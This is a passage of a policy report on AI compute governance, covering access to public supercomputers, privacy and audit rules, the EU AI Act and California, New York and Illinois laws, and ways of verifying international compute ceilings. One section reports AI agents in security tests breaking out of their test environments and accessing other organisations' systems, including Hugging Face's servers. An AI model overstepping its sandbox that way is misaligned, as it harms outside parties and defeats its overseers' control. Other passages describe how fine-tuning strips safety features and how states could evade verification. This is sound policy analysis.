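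It would also limit some of the scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues cite evidence that tests without access to a model's inner workings can give misleading results. Companies also update or replace their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat an experiment. Anderljung and colleagues think an API could allow fine-tuning and remote study of a model's internals, which would help with the first problem. But more access brings back some of the risk. Users have removed safety features through fine-tuning services, and even detailed output probabilities can reveal facts about a model's design that its developer wants to keep secret.

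Anderljung and colleagues expected developers to become more reluctant to let others download their models. This has happened with the leading American models, but Chinese companies and others still release strong open models, which Epoch AI estimates are only a few months behind the frontier. A researcher blocked by an API can often download one of these and run it elsewhere.

Public programmes face a further conflict if they want to control the models their users train. Heim and Anderljung suggest that the American programme host such models itself, so that other researchers can use them under supervision. Isambard-AI's users, however, must share their useful results with the public. A programme with this rule would need an exception to keep a dangerous model behind an API, and someone would have to decide when the exception applied.

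### Privacy, workload and the choice of provider

Shared computers differ in how much their operators may inspect. The *Personal Data and Privacy Policy* of Cirrus, a British supercomputer, allows the operator to monitor anything users send over the internet and any data or software they store on the machine. At NSCC, Singapore's national supercomputing centre, the *Data Management and Retention Policy* bars staff from opening users' files without consent unless the chief executive authorises it on suspicion of fraud or misuse.

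The Singaporean rule seems better suited to research. A university team may have medical records or an unpublished discovery on the machine, and routine inspection would expose these to administrators who have no reason to suspect misuse. The rule still allows a full investigation when job records give serious cause for concern. Those records can be fairly detailed. For example, Cambridge Research Computing Service's *SRCPS Privacy Policy*, which covers a secure research platform, lists login times, the resources each job consumed and the use of licensed software. Monitoring these records also intrudes on privacy, since they show when people work and with which tools.

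Checking also takes staff time. If a programme with 900 projects inspected 5 per cent of them a year, at two days each, it would need 90 working days. A team that misused its compute would still have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding inspection that year. Inspecting every very large project and a small random sample of the others would be more efficient, because one large project can use as much compute as a hundred small ones.

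The programme also has to keep monitoring use after a project formally ends. Empire AI, a computing consortium in New York State, gives users whose allocation has run out three more months on its free, low-priority queues. This is a sensible way to use idle chips, but it means the original quota no longer limits total use.

Strict checks may drive users to other providers. Replacing a grant of 10,000 GPU-hours would cost $56,000 at the rental price of $5.60 an hour used earlier. Most doctoral students could not pay that, so they would probably accept a lot of paperwork in return for free computing time. A startup with investors could pay it easily, as could a well-funded group that wants to hide its work. Programmes therefore have the most power over the users with the fewest alternatives, and they risk losing companies that dislike the delay and anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny.

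## What reporting and audit laws cover

The EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois bind anyone who trains a large enough model, whoever owns the chips, whereas the terms of a compute grant bind only the people who accept it. Legislators wrote these laws to manage the dangers of advanced AI, but some of the records the laws require would also help check pledges about compute.

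### The four laws compared

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies, are classed as "large" and have more duties.

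The first version of New York's law combined the same compute threshold with a second test, compute costs above $100 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that version, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's wording replaced much of it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses California's thresholds but adds a yearly audit.

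| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who has the most duties | Providers of systemic-risk models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main documents | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Report on each new model; safety framework; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California, plus registration | Same as California, plus registration |
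| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

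The state fines are small compared with the cost of training. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $390 million at 40 per cent of peak speed and the rental price of $5.60 an hour used earlier. California's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.25 per cent of that. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

Only Illinois requires regular checks by someone other than the developer or the regulator. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report and may redact trade secrets and security details. State officials also receive the redacted version.

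Even this audit would not check a ceiling pledge. It tests whether the developer followed the law's rules on safety and publication, and neither those rules nor California's require the developer to state how much compute it used. The report on each new model must give details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training FLOP. Regulators therefore could not tell from these reports whether a company had kept a promise to stay under 10^27 FLOP. Illinois could add this requirement without a new law, because its agency can decide what else large developers must include in the disclosure statement they file every year. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to record training compute in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can request.

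A company can also make its own ceiling pledge enforceable by writing it into its published safety framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for not following its framework or for misleading the public about following it. But the company could drop the pledge at any time, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Employees could also reveal a broken pledge. SB 53 protects staff who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. This may exclude the engineers who schedule training runs and know most about the runs' size, although California's general whistleblower law may still protect them.

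### A university model of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a university group trains a language model with 10^24 FLOP on a public supercomputer and publishes the weights. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the training takes about 700,000 H100-hours, half the largest award in Britain's open-access call.

None of the state laws regulates this compute, because the model used a hundredth of the amount at which they start to apply. The group therefore doesn't need a research exemption, and its university's revenue makes no difference.

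The position in the EU is less clear. The model exceeds the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models but not its threshold for systemic risk. The AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A group that shared the weights only with other researchers could probably rely on this exclusion. Its claim would be weaker if it let anyone use the model for any purpose, including commercial products. It might still argue that a university's free release is not a commercial activity, and that the model was therefore never placed on the market as the Act defines it.

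If both arguments fail, the group must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It does not have to provide technical documentation to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model if it releases the model under an open-source licence. A licence that limits the model to research strengthens the case for the research exclusion but gives up this open-source exemption.

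Open-source developers lose this exemption if their model carries systemic risk. The winning model in the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge could pass the systemic-risk threshold, since the prize amounts to roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP by the estimate given earlier. The winning consortium would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

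Exemptions from the state laws would matter only to a university that trained a model a hundred times larger than the group's. Training it would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months, or all of JUPITER for about four months. The revenue test wouldn't exempt many large research universities, which often take in well over $500 million a year.

The three states would treat such a university differently. California has no exemption for academic institutions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so Stanford would have the same duties as a large company. New York exempts the Empire AI consortium, as well as the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Columbia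 could therefore be exempt, while Stanford would have duties for the same research if it released the model in New York. Illinois's definition of a developer covers individuals, companies and other non-governmental organisations, so the private Northwestern University would be covered, while the public University of Illinois probably would not.

Many academics start from a company's open model instead of training their own. California's definition of a frontier developer counts the compute that a person has used or intends to use. A group that fine-tunes an open frontier model on a few chips therefore appears to have no duties, even if it removes the model's safety features. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

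### Why the thresholds are so high

California's legislature wanted to monitor the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." The revenue test has a similar purpose, since a large company can more easily handle the paperwork. A compute threshold also lets developers tell before training whether the law will apply to them.

The main objection is that algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. If efficiency triples every year, a rough estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about four years. The university group in the example could then reach that capability without having any duties under state law. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, the estimate for pretraining small models, the same drop would take about eleven years. Distillation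 could make this happen sooner, because the state laws don't count the compute used to train the stronger model.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

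However, the department's main task is to keep the definitions focused on frontier models, which may mean raising the threshold. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful at the time of writing. A higher threshold would keep the number of covered models small, but models with today's most dangerous capabilities would fall below it sooner.

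Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would bring in many startups and some university projects, most of them probably harmless. The European Commission can be more selective by designating a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if training it took less than 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would first have to find out what the model can do, which is harder than counting FLOP.

California could also set conditions as a supplier of compute. SB 53 provides for planning a public cluster, CalCompute, that would widen access to computing power. A 14-member consortium is to recommend how to choose the cluster's users and projects, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The plan could include tiered access, so a project too small for the state's reporting rules might still face review when it applied for time on the cluster.

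### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

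The Commission then turned to AI agents that escaped from their test environments. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

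On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, and how many of those were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A reporting duty reveals only what developers notice and choose to disclose, and a duty to report compute would have the same limit.

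Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The exclusion also matters for ceiling pledges, because a company that trained a very large model and never released it might stay outside the EU's rules. California's definition of a frontier developer applies from the start of training, and large developers must also send summaries to the state about the risks from using their models internally.

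The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty when Hardwareluxx reported on the EU's requests, and it appears to have done neither by early December. No fine under California's law appears to be public.

On 10 November, New York opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems and help review companies' safety frameworks, which could give the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the developers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state can act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokeswoman did not explain how. A week after the portal opened, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, and the unit has encouraged AI companies' employees to submit complaints, according to Crowell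 & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

### Voluntary access for outsiders

Two voluntary promises from September 2026 could let outsiders check things these laws do not cover. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to doing this and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

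Embedded evaluators could examine a model before its release, when the EU's rules may not yet apply. If they could also see the logs from the company's clusters, they could add up the compute used in each training run and compare it with the ceiling the company pledged. But this depends on what the company lets them see and publish, and the company can end the arrangement if it is voluntary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on audits. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own controls, including any compute limit it has set for itself. Unlike the Illinois audit, the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk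 its reputation.

### When the developer, the chips and the users are in different countries

Training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a rented cluster in New York might be enough to bring a Canadian company under the RAISE Act. The Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York, and The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of a developer's headquarters alone does not decide whether it is covered. The company's duties in the EU would depend on whether it put the model on the market there.

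If the same company instead rents chips in Malaysia and offers the model only in Asia, it probably escapes all four laws, leaving its compute unregulated by them because it lies outside their jurisdiction. However, Crowell & Moring argue that the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. On that reading, a frontier developer could escape them only by keeping its model away from American users, which few large companies would want to do.

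The four laws place these duties on model developers, not cluster owners. Unless a cloud provider checks its customers for other reasons, the government of the country hosting the chips may never learn of a large training run.

Regulators may also struggle to combine what each of them knows. California and Illinois keep incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidential. Each state can share incident reports with its own legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but neither state's law lists foreign regulators among the recipients. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries of internal risks. The European Commission could ask the company for the same information, but it would need to know what to ask for.

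Sharing between American states may be easier. New York put its AI office inside its financial regulator, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states use an existing financial regulation platform as a secure channel. This would help states spot differences in what a company tells each of them, but it would not include foreign regulators.

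One audit is unlikely to satisfy all of a company's regulators. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules include independent audits and reporting duties at least as strict. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary. Illinois has no such arrangement for audits done for another state or country. California also accepts equivalent federal rules, but only for incident reporting. The European Commission can read the published version of an Illinois audit, but it would still have to judge for itself whether the company had met the AI Act's different requirements.

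## How limits on compute could be verified between countries

California and the European Union can fine a developer that breaks their rules, but neither can fine a foreign government that trains a large model in secret. If the United States and China both promised to keep training below a compute ceiling, each would want to check the other's data centres for itself while keeping foreign inspectors away from its own models, data and military secrets.

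The evidence on whether such checks could work comes mostly from design studies, in which researchers propose a method, look for ways a state could cheat, and ask specialists what they have overlooked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as chip security and international relations. Studies like this can find weaknesses in a scheme but can't show how well it would withstand an intelligence service that spent years trying to defeat it. In the closest thing to a trial that the paper describes, the UK AI Security Institute worked with willing partners, Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, to run safety tests on models without exposing confidential material.

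### Accounting for the chips' time

Most proposals for checking a ceiling use compute accounting. A country reports what its large clusters did, and outsiders check that the report is true and complete. Baker and colleagues divide this into four claims:

- The reported jobs ran as described.
- Those jobs followed the agreed rules.
- The reported clusters did no other large jobs.
- The country has no large clusters that it failed to report.

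If all four claims are true, the country can't have broken the rules on a large scale. A country that wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors check least well. For example, if inspectors would notice a falsely described job 90 per cent of the time but a hidden cluster only 30 per cent, a country trying to avoid detection would hide a cluster.

Inspectors can check a country's report of a training run by repeating parts of the run. Developers normally save copies of a model as it trains, so an inspector can start from one copy, run the reported code on the reported data, and see whether the result is close to the next copy. Suppose a country reports a training run in 1,000 segments and 50 of them are false. Inspectors who repeat 60 segments chosen at random have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. If only ten segments are false, the chance falls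 below half, so sampling is much less reliable at catching small falsifications than large ones.

The total has to add up as well. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours to account for every 90 days. If the reported jobs explain 97 per cent of those hours, the other 3 per cent could perform

0.03 × 21.6 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

That gap would hardly matter under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but it could hide almost an entire training run of 10^24 FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, a gap of only 0.3 per cent would hide the same amount of computation.

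Baker and colleagues limit their claims to thousands of chips running for several months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from measurement error. Three thousand H100s would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Verifying a much lower ceiling would require more precise methods than they describe.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. A complete layer has a way to check each of the four claims, so it could in principle be enough on its own, with the other layers as backup.

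| Layer | What it could detect | What it needs | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Jobs that differ from the report; locked chips would also refuse to work in a hidden cluster | Chips that resist tampering and that both sides trust | Early versions on sale, but a capable state could probably break them |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the reported job | Devices that both sides have examined; readable traffic | The strongest versions require redesigned networking hardware |
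| Sensors and repeated jobs | Power use that the reported jobs can't explain; results that inspectors can't reproduce | Up to one sensor per chip; a secure cluster for repeating jobs | Several unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that an employee knows about and will report | Safe, private contact with inspectors | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to employees; agreed limits on the questions | Could start with little preparation |
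| National intelligence | Hidden clusters, secret projects and tampering | Capable intelligence agencies | Already used for other treaties |

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used. With "secure boot", a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job. "Confidential computing" lets an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this technology.

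However, researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' products. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware faults after making a chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. A country would also have to trust security features that its rival might have designed or manufactured.

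Monitoring devices separate from the chip avoid some of these problems. Both sides could agree on a simple design, watch the factory make the devices, and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. But a device outside the chip can measure the chip's activity only indirectly. Putting a power meter on each rack of servers would take far fewer devices than putting a sensor on each chip, but the meters' larger margin of error would leave more room for unreported work.

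Inspectors would also need a cluster that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues suggest that the country under inspection could control all communication out of the building, to prevent leaks, while the inspectors supplied and operated the computers, to prevent faked results.

None of these devices would help much with a cluster that inspectors didn't know about. To detect such clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, using cameras and hard-to-fake identification numbers. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace. Satellite images, company accounts and suppliers' records could provide clues, but a state could hide a data centre underground or inside another kind of building.

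Methods that rely on people are simpler because large projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Employees could see part of what their employer had told inspectors. They could also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting alone would not mark anyone as an informant. But a government could give a secret project to a small team that it trusted and watched closely. Baker and colleagues also expect the number of employees to fall as AI systems do more of the engineering, although secret data centres would still need managers and maintenance staff.

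Intelligence agencies can look for another country's violations without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weaker agencies could rely to some extent on the rivalry between the United States and China, since each would want to expose the other's cheating.

The six layers of verification would probably not fail independently. If they did, and each missed half of all violations, all six together would miss fewer than 2 per cent. But a small, loyal team at a hidden site could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews at the same time, and the sensors and network taps in known data centres would detect nothing. Finding such a site would depend mostly on chip tracking and intelligence, or on locked chips if someone managed to build them.

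### A neutral data centre, or more inspectors

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests a way to check computations without revealing them. Special devices in a data centre's network would produce "cryptographic commitments", which are short strings of characters calculated from data. A string doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later has the data can recalculate the string to check whether the data has changed.

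The country would keep its models and code secret while it worked. Later it would bring them to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would recalculate the strings to confirm that the country had brought the real data. They would then test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result. In a second version, the confidential computing features in existing AI chips would produce the strings, so no new network devices would be needed.

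Harack's team at Oxford is more hopeful about those existing features than Baker and colleagues, who expect skilled attackers to break them. But Harack's team also calls for research into how well the features resist very sophisticated attacks, so the disagreement may be small. Harack's team thinks both versions could run side by side, so a cheater would have to defeat two different technologies.

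They rate how easily countries could verify several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Supply AI chips to another country | Yes, if the supplier accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Limit what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Limit AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

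By these ratings, countries could already check a promise to build and share a joint cluster. Members would normally see enough of the cluster's work to know whether anyone misused it. A limit on compute is much harder to verify because each country would have to show that it had not done a forbidden training run anywhere.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies more on physical access. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras straight away. Timing a chip's replies to servers around the world might eventually confirm its location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if a server gets a reply within five milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be less than about 750 kilometres away. But each chip would need a secret digital key to identify it, and anyone who extracted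 the key could fake the chip's location.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside world. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast connections among themselves but a slow one to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but it would be much less useful in a large training run, which needs far more communication. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code, which makes this one of the least intrusive methods.

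Another option Scher and Thiergart describe is a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect most of the other methods to need years of research.

All three studies conclude that strong verification is possible but that most of the technology isn't ready. The field is small and the studies share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage helped write both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Funding has been small too. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one of the main hardware designs, about the cost of renting a thousand H100s for a month at the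 price used earlier.

### A proposed ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that shows what a strict ceiling on compute would involve. They want to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades.

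The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Further training of models that existed when the agreement began would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Owners could use smaller clusters without monitoring, but the training limits would still apply.

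Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

This determines how long an unmonitored cluster would take to reach each limit:

| Limit | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | 18 days | 9 days |
| 10^23 FLOP: ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 3 months |
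| 10^24 FLOP: ban on all training | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. This is possible if the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at 50 per cent of their peak, as the paper's cost estimates assume. Under the draft, 8-bit operations count in full, so developers couldn't stay below a limit by using less precise numbers.

These limits would greatly change what researchers could do with shared compute. Even a British grant of 10,000 GPU-hours for testing code is enough for a run of 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval. BLOOM and the first OLMo model would also have needed approval, and the largest Apertus model would have been illegal because its training compute was more than six times the ceiling. Princeton would have to keep its 300 H100s in a declared facility. The university could still own them, and researchers could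 use them remotely if the chips had to move.

To get approval for a training run, a developer would submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and either could refuse permission. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any of their chips again.

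Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. But a cluster of that size could perform 10^24 FLOP in three days, and one with 1,000 H100s could do so in about a month. Finding these smaller clusters would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, and police investigations by the country's own government. If that government was cheating, it might not look hard. The draft therefore lets countries demand inspections of suspicious sites, but they would first need a reason to suspect one.

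Many small machines can together do the work of a large cluster, so limiting the size of each cluster would not be enough without also limiting training.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling would leave researchers free to find methods that need less compute. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, estimated from incomplete records that eight H100s were enough for about half of past pretraining methods. The draft lets anyone use 16 without monitoring. Its first limit on training is 10^22 FLOP, five times the 2 × 10^21 FLOP that would have covered about half of the methods, and it applies to each run separately.

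Scher and colleagues start from an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s would need less than one after three years. After five years it would need about 0.07 of an H100, which a good gaming computer could provide. If needs instead fell by a factor of 1.5 a year, the lower estimate for small models, the same run would still need about two H100s after five years.

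Sudden advances in training efficiency could be a problem for verification because they would give inspectors less warning than a gradual trend. By one estimate, the transformer alone made training 7.2 times more efficient. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. It allows exceptions for specialised uses, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approved, since a new method could be a sign of illegal research.

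Limits on research would be the hardest part to verify, because someone can work out a new idea with a notebook or a single computer, whereas a training run uses chips and electricity. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That group may be harder to define than this implies, since people can enter public contests like the ones that made Muon known without working at a leading lab.

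### Objections and replies

Countries may refuse inspections because they fear theft. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the military risk. But a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original, whereas nobody can build a missile from a list of bases. The neutral data centre would protect better against theft because inspectors would see only the test result. The draft treaty gives them supervised access to all the code and data for an approved run, but forbids them to take data away. The code might contain few secrets, since developers could use only approved methods, but the training data could still include medical or commercial records.

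Monitoring could also give governments too much power. Baker and colleagues' proposal reduces this risk by covering only projects with thousands of chips. They also suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone could shut down chips remotely. The draft treaty would cover much smaller clusters, including ones a university department might own, and would involve tracking individual researchers.

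Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would threaten freedom much more. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but someone who doubts that would see a definite loss of privacy in exchange for protection against a danger that may never come.

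Some countries might stay out of an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose denying outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions against countries that still refuse to join.

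Most other countries would find export controls harder to cope with than China has, particularly if China and the United States enforced them together. If other measures failed, the draft agreement would allow members to disrupt a project directly. That might deter some governments, but it could also start a conflict with a country that had never agreed to the rules.

Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement. The draft addresses this by including as many countries as possible and keeping chips away from the rest. Training a very large model abroad would then be difficult, but developing methods would be less difficult, because many methods need only a few chips. A researcher might publish a discovery from abroad, and people in participating countries could then use it secretly. The size of this problem depends on how many skilled people would be willing to leave their home,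 colleagues and equipment.

Any fixed limit becomes less effective as chips and methods improve. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately for 30 days in an emergency, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could prevent any particular capability forever. They suggest using it to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. This goal is more modest than stopping progress for decades, and it doesn't require governments to suppress new ideas indefinitely.

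### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced agreements to start a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Its stated purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, the two governments' statements were almost identical, except that the American one used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The agreed wording did not commit either country to report its chips, limit its training runs or admit inspectors.

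InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported in late September that the White House had not said when the US-China channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the countries would share.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were still establishing their channel for AI dialogue, and that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could help inspectors judge whether a model followed agreed safety rules, but would not help them find an unreported computing cluster.

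In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system that required large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. A compute ceiling would need a similar system for reporting clusters and training runs. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the current relationship could support, although he said dialogue could build confidence.

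Scher and colleagues also propose starting with confidence-building and openness before moving to stricter limits. The dialogue could become such a step, but neither government has said it is meant to lead to a ceiling.

The calls to slow AI development that came before the summit led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise access for outside evaluators. Baker and colleagues list voluntary corporate commitments as one way to run pilot programmes. If the evaluators had access to the companies' job logs, they could test compute accounting and measure how much chip time it leaves unexplained.
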